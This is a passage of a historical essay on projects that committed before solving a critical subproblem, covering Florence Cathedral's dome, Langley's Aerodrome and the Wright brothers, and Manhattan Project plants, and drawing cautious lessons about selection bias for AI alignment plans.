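# Projects that committed before solving a critical subproblem: the historical record and what it implies for AI alignment plans

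## What it means to start before a critical problem is solved

Large projects often begin before anyone knows how to do every part of them. Usually the missing part is small, or somebody has done something similar elsewhere. Occasionally the whole project depends on it, and the people in charge spend the money anyway, expecting someone to find the answer before they need it. This happened with aviation, the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and nuclear power. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are doing it now, making increasingly capable systems without a reliable way to ensure that those systems do what people intend.

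Florence Cathedral is an old example with unusually good records. The city founded it in 1296, but the dome came into the plans later. Toker's *Florence Cathedral* (1978) explains that no document records what the first architect, Arnolfo di Cambio, planned, and the foundations that Toker dug up under the crossing in 1973 fit a smaller octagon. In August 1367 the planners widened the dome from 62 to 72 braccia (about 36 to 42 metres) and chose a model by Neri di Fioravante that had no external buttresses. According to Saga's *This Renaissance 'superdome' took more than 100 years to build* (2022), the cathedral's board of works and its architects swore every year on the model and on the Bible to complete the dome as specified.

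When work began on Florence's cathedral, nobody knew how to build its dome. No one had built a dome that size since antiquity, as Manetti, Bellucci and Bagnoli (2019) note in *The construction of Brunelleschi's dome in Florence in the fifteenth century*. Masons normally laid a dome over a temporary wooden frame (centring), which carried the weight until the shell could support itself, but no one could make timbers long and strong enough for this one. The builders carried on with the walls, and by 1413 they had raised the drum, the eight-sided ring of masonry on which the dome would sit. According to Finestre sull'Arte's *Brunelleschi's dome that stunned the world*, they could then no longer put off the problem. The competition for a solution came five years later.

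Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith, offered to build the dome as two shells, one inside the other, without centring. The overseers appointed him in 1420 and agreed to do without it for the first 57 feet. Mueller (2014) writes in *Brunelleschi's Dome* that beyond that height they would see how the work went, because "only practical experience will teach that which is to be followed". In 1426 they let him continue. Cracks opened in the nave in 1429, and he shored up the walls with iron bars. Pope Eugenius IV consecrated the cathedral in March 1436, nearly seventy years after the planners had fixed the width of the dome.

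### Commitments and bets

A subproblem is critical if a project cannot reach its stated goal, or cannot reach it safely, without solving it. The cathedral's dome was critical, but its bell tower was not, because a cathedral works without one.

A project is committed once money, construction or a public promise makes it hard to stop. This rarely happens in a single day. In 1367 the Florentines could still have easily changed their minds about the dome. The yearly oath made that embarrassing, and building the drum then fixed the dome's width and eight-sided shape. A deferred-solution bet is a commitment that people make before a critical subproblem is solved, expecting that someone will solve it in time.

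Managers of big public programmes have a standard rule against starting before a critical problem is solved. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, uses the narrower term "critical technology". Its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) defines this as a technology that is new, or used in a new way, and that a system needs in order to meet its performance requirements within a set cost and schedule. A critical subproblem can also be something other than a technology, such as getting a price to fall or finding a town that will accept a site.

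GAO wants proof that each critical technology works in its intended setting before an agency commits to developing the product. The usual measure is the technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9. In the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, level 1 means someone has observed and reported the basic principles. At level 4 a component works in the laboratory, at level 7 a full-scale prototype works in the relevant environment, and at level 9 the system is in operation. For major weapon programmes, the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* sets the threshold at a demonstration in a relevant environment, roughly level 6, before Milestone B, the approval to begin full development.

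The US Army's Future Combat Systems, a programme of new weapons and computer systems, fell far short of that standard. Halfway through its schedule, 42 of its 44 critical elements were still immature, according to Nextgov's *GAO Guide Helps Agencies Tell When Emerging Tech is Primetime Ready* (2016), and the Pentagon later cancelled it. Still, the case for the rule is mostly about cost and schedule. An earlier GAO report, *Best Practices*, named immature technology as a main source of trouble in weapon programmes, but it also granted that the Pentagon's traditional approach "has produced superior weapons", though late and over budget. Someone who cares more about getting a system at all than about its price might reasonably break the rule.

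### Three kinds of gap

How risky a bet is depends a good deal on what is missing. In the mildest case people have the science and lack the engineering. Florence belongs here, more or less. Roman builders had put up domes on this scale, so a very wide masonry dome was plainly possible. What nobody had was a way to raise one on an octagonal drum without buttresses or centring. ("More or less", because nobody in 1420 could calculate a stress either. Brunelleschi worked from models and experience, and the mathematics arrived centuries later.)

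A project is in a worse position when the science it needs is missing. The princes who paid alchemists to turn lead into gold had furnaces, money and patient staff, but more of these would not have helped, because changing one element into another takes nuclear physics. Until the science exists, nobody can sensibly estimate when the problem will be solved or be sure that it can be.

Some gaps go unnoticed at the time of commitment. In August 1339 the council of Siena, Florence's rival, voted by 212 to 132 for a cathedral so large that the existing church would become its transept. Building slowed after the plague of 1348. It then stopped, partly because the economy had collapsed and partly because, as Opera della Metropolitana's *Panorama and New Cathedral* relates, parts of the new structure turned out to be unstable. In 1357 the city's governors ordered the unsound parts demolished. An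 unnoticed gap is not strictly a bet, because nobody chose to run the risk. But a project can easily have both, and the people working hard on the gap they know about may be the least likely to notice the other.

### Judging a bet as it stood at the time

A project's outcome alone is a poor guide to whether people were right to bet on it, because luck also affects the outcome. Asking the same five questions about every case helps in judging the decision.

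When the Florentines committed to building their dome, their evidence that anyone could solve the problem was the ruins of Rome and a scale model that showed what the dome should look like but not how to build it. On the modern technology readiness scale, that is perhaps level 2, a concept without a proof.

Parallel routes are different attempts at the same subproblem, run at once so that the project can survive if one fails. The building accounts of the Opera di Santa Maria del Fiore, the board of works, record payments for about a dozen models of the dome in December 1418 alone, along with fees for the masters who judged whether Brunelleschi's was feasible. The overseers searched widely among models, but they used only one method on the drum itself and had no second one partly built in case it failed.

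Is a representative test possible before real use, one that reproduces the conditions closely enough to reveal the failure that matters? One of the competing models for Florence's cathedral dome was apparently a large structure of small bricks, according to the Italian Art Society's *Florence is dominated by the silhouette of its cathedral dome* (2017). A model like that could show whether fresh brickwork would hold without support, but not what tens of thousands of tons would do to the walls below. The overseers' real test was the first 57 feet of the dome itself. It was useful, since in March 1422, two years into construction, they ordered a change to brick and narrower corner piers to save weight. But it was lenient, because the walls of a dome lean further inwards as they rise, so the lowest part is the easiest to keep standing.

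Projects differ in whether they can wait or stop while a critical problem remains unsolved. Florence could wait because the delay was humiliating but not dangerous. For decades, rain fell through the cathedral roof onto the place where the high altar should have stood. A project with a war to win or a rival close behind is less able to wait.

Could people try again after a failure? A failure is irretrievable if nobody can repair the project or make a second attempt. A collapse in Florence would have killed masons and wrecked the east end of the church, but the city would have survived to clear the rubble, and when cracks appeared in 1429, Brunelleschi had time to deal with them. If people can try again, weak answers to the other questions matter much less, because a failure can teach them what their tests did not reveal.

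As for how the bets end, there are five possibilities:

- People solve the problem in time.
- They solve it late.
- They never solve it, and the programme ends.
- They never solve it, and the programme continues without it.
- The matter is still open.

A programme can continue without a critical part by lowering its goal, or by keeping the goal and accepting an unsafe way of reaching it. It can be hard to say whether a solution came "in time" or "late", since that depends on when the project needed it. In Florence, the builders had finished the cathedral's nave by about 1380, but the church then had no dome for more than half a century. "Solved late" is the fairer label for this case, though most people tell the story as a triumph.

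### AI alignment and the pull of famous successes

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this for systems far more capable than people, but the leading companies are building towards such systems anyway, partly on the plan that AI will do much of the missing research. This looks like a bet that the problem can be solved along the way, so people look for precedents. In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant asked whether an atomic physicist would have predicted success just before the American bomb project began. Another replied that the theory of the bomb was considerably further along then than the theory of alignment is now. To simplify, the physicists still needed to find the critical mass of uranium-235 and the rate at which they could separate it from ordinary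 uranium. If that is right, alignment researchers may have a scientific problem to solve, where the bomb makers had an engineering one. There is also little precedent for solving such a problem far in advance. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) followed up 20 leads on people who had tackled a severe and complex problem decades ahead without feedback on whether their efforts worked. It found no clear example, though six cases might qualify on a closer look. This is weak evidence, because the search took only 10 to 20 hours and alignment researchers do get some feedback from the systems that exist today.

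Why the Manhattan Project, though, and not some other wartime programme? Everybody has heard of it, and everybody has heard of it largely because it worked. This is selection on the outcome: choosing cases because they succeeded or failed, which makes any success rate drawn from them unreliable. Suppose that governments make ten deferred-solution bets and three succeed. The true success rate is 30 per cent. If the seven failures drop out of memory, someone who looks back a century later finds three bets and three successes, a rate of 100 per cent. If one spectacular failure stays famous, the rate comes to three in four. More generally, if *p* is the true success rate, and people remember a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures, then

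remembered success rate = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

and this equals *p* only when *a* and *b* are the same. The error can run the other way too. If all seven failures were notorious disasters and only one of the successes stayed in the history books, the bets would seem to pay off one time in eight.

Studying only successes distorts explanations as well as success rates. A stubborn genius may have led each of the three winners, but we can't credit the genius without checking whether one also led each of the seven losers. The textbook chapter *Selecting on the Dependent Variable* points out that even if people who live to 100 regularly take vitamins, we can't infer from this whether vitamins prolong life. Professionals often make this mistake too. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes took three highly regarded studies in comparative politics and tested their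 arguments on cases she had picked without regard to the outcome. Her conclusions differed from the originals in all three.

Builders in this period quite often left cathedrals unfinished, as Manetti and colleagues point out. According to Matracchi and Giorgi's *Siena cathedral_The Duomo Nuovo* (2022), the Sienese had almost completed the body of their new church before they gave it up. Anyone who knows only Florence, where the dome was built, will wrongly conclude that pride and nerve are enough to finish such a project.

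Choosing cases at random would not fix this when there are only a handful. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that very small random samples have serious problems. A random draw of three from the ten bets above would include no successes 29 per cent of the time. It makes more sense to include failures and unfinished projects deliberately, examine closely why each project turned out as it did, and leave estimates of the success rate to studies of hundreds or thousands of projects.

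## Powered flight: Langley's Aerodrome and the Wright brothers, 1896 to 1903

In 1901 Wilbur Wright, a bicycle maker from Dayton, Ohio, divided the problem of building a flying machine into three parts: wings to hold it up, an engine and propellers to drive it, and a way to balance and steer it in the air. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, was also trying to build one. He built an excellent engine and a full-size machine before he had a proper way to control it. Wilbur and his brother Orville worked on control first and left the engine until last. They flew on 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's machine crashed into the Potomac on its second and final attempt.

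### Langley scales up

On 6 May 1896, Langley, an astronomer, launched an unpiloted, steam-driven model from a catapult on a houseboat. Aerodrome No. 5 ("aerodrome" was his word for a flying machine) flew for 90 seconds, covered some 3,300 feet (about a kilometre), and came down gently on the river. Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* calls this the first successful flight of an unpiloted, engine-driven craft of substantial size. The model weighed 30 pounds and its wings spanned less than 14 feet, according to Monash University.

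The US War Department funded a larger machine. In November 1898, one of its boards allotted $25,000 for a machine that could carry a man, with the understanding that another $25,000 would follow. The board paid the second sum in December 1899. Both dates come from the board's own report, reprinted in *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911).

At that point Langley had good evidence about lift and power but much less about control, and he knew it. In 1891 he had calculated that one horsepower could keep about 200 pounds in level flight at 40 miles an hour, but he added that real flight also meant taking off, staying level and landing safely, which belonged to an art nobody had yet explored. His provisional answer was to build stability into the machine's shape. He set the wings in a shallow V, so that a machine that tipped sideways would tend to roll back, and added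 a tail that tended to bring the nose level. Both had worked on the models.

The pilot of the large machine had limited control over its balance. *The 1914 Tests of the Langley "Aerodrome"* (Abbot, 1942) includes Orville Wright's list of the machine's features. The pilot could steer with a rudder and adjust the angle of the tail with a wheel beside his shoulder. If a wing dropped, he had no control for raising it and had to rely on the V shape of the wings. The Wrights had considered the same shape and rejected it because it kept a machine rocking and was useful only in calm air.

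No manufacturer could supply a suitable engine, so Langley's team developed its own. It produced more than 50 horsepower and weighed 120 pounds. Major Montgomery Macomb, the War Department's observer, called it one of the most remarkable results of the project. The whole machine weighed 850 pounds with its pilot, 28 times as much as the 1896 model, and the builders had left a very small margin of safety to keep the weight down. Macomb described the machine as "delicate and frail" but expected later versions to correct the fault.

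Langley's team tested what it could. In August 1903 it flew a quarter-size model. It also held the steel frame by its ends while four men jumped up and down on the middle. Because the machine would have to land on water, the builders soaked its varnished wing ribs for 24 hours to check that the glue would hold, and it did. But weeks of river fog later got through the varnish and softened the glue, and the ribs sprang open. The workmen bound them with surgeon's tape. The soaking had seemed harsher than anything the ribs would meet in use, but it was not a representative test. The full-size wings would not be tested at flying speed until the launch, with a man aboard.

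### Two launches into the Potomac

On 7 October 1903, Langley's chief assistant, Charles Manly, started the Aerodrome's engine on the roof of a houseboat near Widewater, Virginia, and gave the order to release it. The machine ran down 60 feet of track in three seconds. At the end Manly felt a jerk, and the nose dropped. He turned the wheel that controlled the tail as far as it would go, but it had no effect, and a moment later he was under water. He swam out unhurt.

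By December the War Department's money had been gone for nearly two years. Langley had been drawing on a Smithsonian fund and did not want to take more, so the team decided it was "now or never". At 4.45 pm on 8 December, Manly launched again in failing light, with gusts of up to 18 miles an hour and blocks of ice in the river. The tail and rear wings broke up, and the machine pitched up until it stood on end, then fell on its back into the river with Manly underneath. He ripped his jacket in two to get free, then had to dive again to get round a block of ice.

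Manly told reporters on 7 October that faulty balancing had caused the failure. Langley, who had been in Washington, corrected this the next day and blamed the launching gear. A pin on the front guy-post, a strut below the wings that anchored the bracing wires, had apparently caught on the launching car and pulled the nose down. The evidence for this is quite good, since the workmen found the fitting bent and a photograph shows the post pushed back by 30 degrees. Langley and Manly concede that the cause of the December failure remains partly a mystery. The foreman saw the tail dragging on the track before the machine left it, but he could not say why.

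Engineers who have since studied the machine tend to blame its structure. In 2004 Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel and found that at launch the air would have twisted the wings nose-down and loaded the lower guy-posts beyond their breaking point. The two explanations are compatible, since a post that was about to break could also have snagged. Manly pointed to short flights in 1907 by the French aviator Louis Blériot, who used Langley's wing arrangement and covered up to about 140 metres at a time. These flights suggest that the layout could fly, but Blériot balanced his machine by sliding his body back and forth, and he crashed it when he moved too far forward.

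Whichever account is right, neither launch showed Langley whether a pilot could control the machine, because it never reached free flight. The War Department's board refused further money, fearing that Congress would cut its budget. A few businessmen offered to pay if they could later profit from the work, but Langley turned them down on principle. When he died in 1906, the programme was over and he had not solved the critical subproblem.

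### The Wrights start with control

In 1901, Wilbur thought other people had more or less solved two of his three classes of difficulty. They knew how to build wings that could lift a man and an engine, and engines light enough to drive them. *The Early History of the Airplane* cites an 8,000-pound machine that lifted itself off the ground in 1893 but crashed because its operators could not balance or steer it. Wilbur wrote that "all other difficulties are of minor importance" once someone has solved balance and steering.

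Earlier glider pilots, such as the German Otto Lilienthal, had balanced by swinging their bodies. The Wrights saw that this would not work on a larger machine, because the force of a gust grows with the area of the wing while the pilot's weight stays the same. They used wing warping instead, in which the pilot twisted the wings so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The steeper end produced more lift and rose, and the machine rolled. Since the correcting force came from the wind, it grew along with the disturbance.

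They also wanted practice. Lilienthal had flown for only about five hours in five years before a crash killed him in 1896, which would be too little practice even for cycling through a busy street. So the brothers planned to fly a glider on a rope, like a kite, in the steady sea winds at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, with one of them aboard for hours at a time.

The Wrights' first two gliders performed worse than they expected. The 1900 glider needed a much stronger wind than they had calculated, so they got only about a dozen glides and two minutes of practice. For 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area, but the new glider produced about a third of the lift they expected. They had assumed that the published lift figures were sound, so they had not recognized lift as an unsolved problem.

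The standard calculation was

lift = *k* × *V*² × *A* × *C*

where *V* is the wind speed in miles an hour, *A* is the wing area in square feet, and *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle. The number *k*, the Smeaton coefficient, is the pressure in pounds that a wind of one mile an hour exerts on a square foot of flat surface facing it. With the accepted *k* of 0.005 and Lilienthal's *C* of 0.545 for an angle of three degrees, a wing of 308 square feet in a 17-mile wind should lift 243 pounds, almost exactly the weight of the 1901 glider and its pilot. In practice it could not lift even its own 100 pounds at that angle. The brothers worked out that *k* was nearer 0.0033, according to NASA. Putting that into the formula brings the prediction down to 160 pounds, which accounts for about half of the missing lift. For the rest, Wilbur suspected an anemometer that read too high, some interference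 between the upper and lower wings, and errors in Lilienthal's table.

That autumn they built a small wind tunnel in Dayton to find out. They tested more than 200 surfaces and drew up full tables for nearly 50 of them at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The impact of the tunnel*. To their surprise, Lilienthal's table was largely correct, according to the Commission. The Smeaton coefficient was wrong, and the curve of Lilienthal's wing was inefficient. With their own data, they could now choose a better wing.

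The 1901 glider also had a worse problem. When the pilot warped the wings in free flight, the machine sometimes turned the opposite way from what the kite trials had led the brothers to expect, and the wing that should have risen sank. The wing at the steeper angle gained lift but also met more resistance, which slowed it and so reduced its lift. Rolling and turning (yaw) were therefore coupled, and a pilot could not correct one without disturbing the other. A fixed vertical fin at the back made the glider, in the Wrights' words, "absolutely dangerous". They eventually solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the warping and pushed the nose back the right way. About a century later, Hyde and his co-authors tested a reproduction of the 1901 glider in a full-scale wind tunnel and found it controllable, but with the same unwanted turn, now called adverse yaw.

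With the new wings and the rudder, the brothers made nearly 1,000 glides in September and October 1902. Several were longer than 600 feet, and some were into winds of 36 miles an hour. The brothers paid for everything themselves. They gave no total, writing only that the cost "was not great" and stayed within what they could afford for a hobby.

### An engine nobody would sell them

The Wrights had also deferred two subproblems. They spent three seasons on gliders, assuming they could buy an engine when they needed one and borrow propeller theory from shipbuilders. Both assumptions proved wrong in the winter of 1902 to 1903.

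The Wrights wrote to several motor builders asking for at least 8 horsepower in no more than 200 pounds. Most replied that they were too busy. One offered a single-cylinder motor, but the brothers suspected it was less powerful than its rating. So they designed their own, and Charles Taylor, the mechanic in their shop, had it running on the test block six weeks later. It produced 16 horsepower for a few seconds and 12 after a minute. If the Wrights' engine weighed the 200 pounds they had planned for, Langley's produced about seven times as much power per pound. But 12 horsepower was 50 percent more than the Wrights needed, and they used the surplus to strengthen the wings.

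The propellers were harder to design. Ships had used screws for a century, yet marine engineers had only rules of thumb, and the brothers could not run a long series of trials. They treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral so that their wind-tunnel tables would apply, but this was still difficult because every part of the problem moved at once. They argued for months, and often each ended up holding the other's original position. The propellers they built turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley had managed.

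Small parts then failed. The propeller shafts cracked, and so did their replacements. The sprockets kept working loose until bicycle-tyre cement held them in place. On 14 December Wilbur stalled the machine after three and a half seconds. On 17 December Orville flew for 12 seconds, and in the last flight of the day Wilbur covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. A gust then rolled the parked machine over and wrecked it.

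This was a safer bet than Langley's, mainly because failure would have done less harm. *Developing a technology with safety in mind* (Jason Crawford, The Roots of Progress, 2023) quotes a letter in which Wilbur explains that, once a machine is under proper control, a failed motor means only "a slow descent and safe landing". But even a good engine does not help a pilot who cannot level the wings. The Wrights could also test an engine on a bench, whereas Langley had no such way to test control. When Octave Chanute, an engineer and friend, warned the Wrights that the drive chains might waste 20 per cent of the power, they hung bags of sand on a chain, measured the friction and found a loss of 5 per cent.

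The Wrights also had better evidence, at least for the engine. Several builders had already made motors whose weight per horsepower was about half the most that Wilbur thought would work. For the propellers, the brothers had only a guess about what shipbuilders knew, and they were lucky that two people could solve the problem by arguing. They could also have waited another year for the engine, because they had a working glider, a bicycle business, and no board or newspaper asking for results.

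Starting with gliders did not make flying safe, though. Lilienthal and the British experimenter Percy Pilcher both started with gliders, and both died in glider crashes. The Wrights took more care to limit the harm from a crash, flying low over soft sand and testing the glider without a pilot when they were unsure of it.

### The Hammondsport trials

Langley's supporters still believed that his machine would have flown from a better launcher. In 1914 Charles Walcott, his successor at the Smithsonian, decided to test the machine. Linda Hall Library's *The Return of Langley's Aerodrome* points out that a success might also have helped to break the Wrights' patent. Walcott gave the job to Glenn Curtiss, an aircraft builder who had a strong interest in the result because he had lost a patent case to the Wrights that January. The Smithsonian's representative at the trials, Albert Zahm, also had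 a strong interest, since he had been an expert witness for Curtiss.

Curtiss rebuilt the machine at Hammondsport, New York, put it on floats and ran it across a lake. On 28 May and 2 June it rose from the water several times, for about five seconds at most. It made much longer flights that autumn, but with a modern 80-horsepower engine. Zahm wrote that the team had kept the aeroplane "as nearly as possible in its original condition" for the early trials, a claim that *Maintaining Flow of Misinformation* disputes. The Smithsonian then put the machine on display and eventually labelled it the first man-carrying aeroplane "capable of sustained free flight".

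The objections began almost at once. Griffith Brewer, the Wrights' English patent attorney, visited Hammondsport posing as a journalist and photographed the changes. *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* quotes his letter to the *New York Times* that June, in which he asked why anyone had altered a historic machine to try to make it fly. Orville's later comparison, which Abbot printed, has 35 points. Curtiss had replaced most of the hollow ribs with solid ones, flattened the curve of the wings and reshaped the propellers. He had moved the guy-posts back more than two feet, so that they stood directly under the main spars. He had also given the pilot working controls for pitch and roll, and Zahm himself had sworn in an affidavit that the roll control was identical in principle to the Wrights'.

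Some of the differences made it harder for the machine to fly. With its floats and added bracing it was 320 pounds heavier than in 1903, and the old engine produced only about two-thirds of its former power, so the short hops do not prove that the original lacked the power to fly. A trial in June 1915 is better evidence about the original design. The crew replaced the extra rear bracing with a single post like Langley's, and on the next run the rear wings folded up, much as they had on the Potomac.

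Orville was angry enough to send the 1903 Flyer to a London museum in 1928. In 1942 Charles Abbot, by then the Smithsonian's Secretary, accepted Orville's list as accurate and withdrew the claim that the trials had proved Langley's 1903 machine could fly. The Flyer returned to the United States in 1948.

### How much did the Wrights learn by flying?

Crawford offers the Wrights as a model for developing a dangerous technology, with AI in mind, though he does not claim that their pattern transfers directly. He says they could not have solved control without building and testing a plane, because no theory was good enough to guide them. A commenter on his essay called this technically true but misleading. The commenter argued that testing an aeroplane nobody could control was so dangerous that the Wrights had to solve most of the problem without one. They used kites and a wind tunnel, watched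 birds and tested parts in isolation, and so needed relatively few dangerous flights.

The Wrights did most of the work before they had a powered aeroplane. They used the wind tunnel to study lift and help design the propellers, but it was little use for control. They learned about control largely from nearly 1,000 glides in a full-size aircraft with a man on board. Their kite tests had shown that wing warping worked, but not that it could turn the machine the wrong way. Wilbur compared flying to riding a difficult horse, and wrote that anyone who really wished to learn had to get on rather than sit on the fence in perfect safety and watch.

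Even the brothers' glides down sandhills had given them no chance to discover one control problem. When they began flying in circles near Dayton in 1904, the machine sometimes rolled over sideways whatever the pilot did, although on a straight course he could have righted it at once. In 1905 one of them was circling a honey locust tree when the machine tipped and hit it, and he flew back with a damaged wing. They did not fully solve the problem until the end of that September, almost two years after their first powered flight.

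## The Manhattan Project: factories built before their key parts existed, 1942 to 1945

The Manhattan Project was the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt authorised its full-size factories on 28 December 1942. Less than four weeks earlier, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had run the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, at a power of a few watts. A bomb would need either uranium-235, which nobody had yet separated in a useful amount, or plutonium, which chemists had discovered only in 1941.

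On 5 October 1942, Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for a bomb. He expected an error of perhaps 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him their estimate could be off by a factor of ten. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes Groves's complaint that he was like a caterer who must be ready for anything between ten guests and a thousand.

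Engineers would normally have built pilot plants and learned from them before designing factories. In November 1942 the project's leaders decided to go more or less straight from research to full-scale production, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. That December they hired the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg to design and build a uranium plant, without requiring it to guarantee that the plant would work.

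### K-25 and the missing barrier

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, and since the two are chemically identical, engineers had to separate them by their slight difference in mass. Kellogg's plant, K-25 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was to do this by gaseous diffusion. Its operators would turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pump it against a barrier with millions of microscopic holes. Lighter molecules move a little faster, so slightly more of them get through. The rate falls with the square root of a molecule's mass, and the two kinds of molecule have relative masses of 349 and 352, so the lighter kind has an advantage of

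√(352 / 349) ≈ 1.004

or about 0.4 per cent on each pass at best. The plant had to repeat the step thousands of times, which is why the building covered 44 acres.

The theory was sound, but the building was useless without a barrier. The barrier needed extremely fine holes and had to withstand a highly corrosive gas. By January 1943 Edward Norris, an interior decorator, and Edward Adler, a chemist, had produced a nickel mesh that looked promising. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Decatur, IL* reports that gaseous diffusion had stalled and that Groves ordered full-scale production of the mesh, hoping to revive it. The Houdaille-Hershey Corporation took on the job in April and planned a new factory in Decatur, Illinois. Groves also gave the car maker Chrysler a $75 million contract for the thousands of metal containers that would hold the barrier, according to the National Museum of Nuclear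 Science & History's *Detroit, MI*. According to the K-25 History Center, workers started on the main K-25 building on 16 September 1943, before anyone had a barrier that was good enough.

By then the project's leaders had already lowered their expectations for K-25. In late summer they dropped its most troublesome upper stages, so that it would enrich uranium to about 50 per cent and another Oak Ridge plant, Y-12, would finish the enrichment.

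That autumn Kellex, the company that Kellogg had set up to design K-25, developed a new barrier by combining the Norris-Adler mesh with a rival method based on compressed nickel powder. Kellex wanted to strip the unfinished Decatur factory and re-equip it to make the new barrier. This might delay K-25, but the plant would not depend on a barrier that might never work. Harold Urey, who directed the diffusion research at Columbia University, objected that without the Norris-Adler barrier K-25 could not produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves chose the new barrier in January 1944, and Houdaille-Hershey had to start over on its factory.

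After choosing a barrier, the project still had to learn how to make it. The National Park Service's *K-25 History Center* describes a barrier crisis that was still going on in the summer of 1944, and by then even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it. The first section of K-25 started on 20 January 1945. In March its product was 0.826 per cent uranium-235, barely more than in natural uranium, but it reached 7 per cent in June and 12 per cent in July. The whole plant was running by 15 August, the day after President Truman announced Japan's surrender.

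According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, K-25 cost $512 million, and builders had finished a third of it before anyone solved the barrier problem. If Groves had waited four months, until the January 1944 decision, to start on the main building, and everything afterwards had taken as long as it actually did, the first section would have started operating in May 1945 and the 7 per cent uranium would have arrived in October, after the war. This crude calculation suggests that the early start mattered.

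### The plutonium gun

In January 1943 Groves chose a site at Hanford, in Washington State, for reactors that would turn uranium into plutonium. The chemical company DuPont was to build the reactors and the plants that would extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that would design the bomb had not yet opened.

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, put most of the early effort into a gun, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another. Artillery was familiar, and a gun that worked for plutonium would also work for uranium with minor changes. As a backup, a small group studied implosion, in which explosives placed around the plutonium squeeze it. Nobody had done this before, and its physics was less familiar to the Los Alamos scientists.

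Two plutonium guns arrived in March 1944 and passed their firing tests, but those tests could not reveal a problem with the plutonium itself. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons. Too many neutrons start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium have come together, and the bomb fizzles. The early measurements of spontaneous fission used minute samples made in a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, at Berkeley. In April Los Alamos received its first samples from X-10, an experimental reactor at Oak Ridge, and found a rate five times higher. In a reactor, some plutonium picks up an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often. Glenn Seaborg, whose group had discovered plutonium, had warned that this might happen. The cyclotron samples were not representative of the plutonium that Hanford was going to make.

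The scientists kept measuring until July and got the same result each time. On 17 July 1944 they abandoned the plutonium gun. The first Hanford reactor was almost complete, and nobody had a bomb design that could use its plutonium. But Oppenheimer wrote to Groves the next day that the results were new and might have another explanation, so he would wind the work down in a way that let the laboratory resume it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month.

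Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion in about two weeks. He could move that fast partly because the backup group already had results to build on, including suggestions the mathematician John von Neumann made in late 1943. The uranium gun had also become fairly routine engineering, which freed people to work on the harder problem of implosion.

The Department of Energy's official history *Manhattan Project* (2010) describes implosion in the summer of 1944 as a long shot. On 7 August, Groves promised George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. He also offered small implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well, but he missed that date. The implosion design was too uncertain to use untested, so Groves reluctantly agreed to a full test despite the cost. The designers were confident enough in the uranium gun to do without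 one. On 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun, the implosion device exploded in the New Mexico desert with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

### Xenon at Hanford

Even with a working bomb design, the project still needed plutonium. According to the Department of Energy's *B Reactor*, engineers designed Hanford's B Reactor to run at 250,000 kilowatts, 250 times the design power of the X-10 reactor. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* notes that the design came from very little research, most of it barely a year old.

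The reactor started up just after midnight on 27 September 1944 and ran normally for about three hours, at a higher power than anyone had reached before. Then the power began to fall. By the evening of the 28th the reactor had stopped. The next morning it started again, climbed to its earlier level and then lost power again.

DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt plotted the decline and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* describes how the physicist John Wheeler then worked out the cause. Fission produces radioactive iodine, which decays into xenon-135. The xenon built up and absorbed so many neutrons that the chain reaction stopped. Once the reactor was off, the xenon gradually decayed and the reaction could begin again. X-10 had run for more than ten months without showing this problem because the effect was not noticeable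 at its much lower power.

More uranium would supply enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. But the reactor stood behind shielding ten feet thick, and once it had operated, radiation made much of it impossible to work on. The extra fuel fit only because DuPont had built 2,004 fuel channels instead of the 1,500 in the original design. According to a letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start-up*, the reactor reached steady power with about 1,950 channels in use, which left less than 3 per cent spare.

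People who were there gave different reasons for the extra channels. The letter in Physics Today treats a one-third margin as normal practice in chemical engineering at the time. Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure* gives more credit to foresight, reporting that Wheeler had warned that fission products such as xenon might "poison" the reaction and that the DuPont engineer George Graves had insisted on leaving room for more fuel. In recollections published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a colleague of Graves remembered going with him to tell DuPont's manufacturing director that the reactor would probably fail to reach its design power. The change came just in time, as the shield blocks were about to leave for Hanford.

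These accounts are reasonably consistent, because engineers used to leaving a margin would have been more willing to listen to a physicist's vague worry. Some of the project's other scientists had complained that DuPont was being too cautious.

The first irradiated fuel came out of the reactor on Christmas Day 1944, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945.

### Running several routes at once

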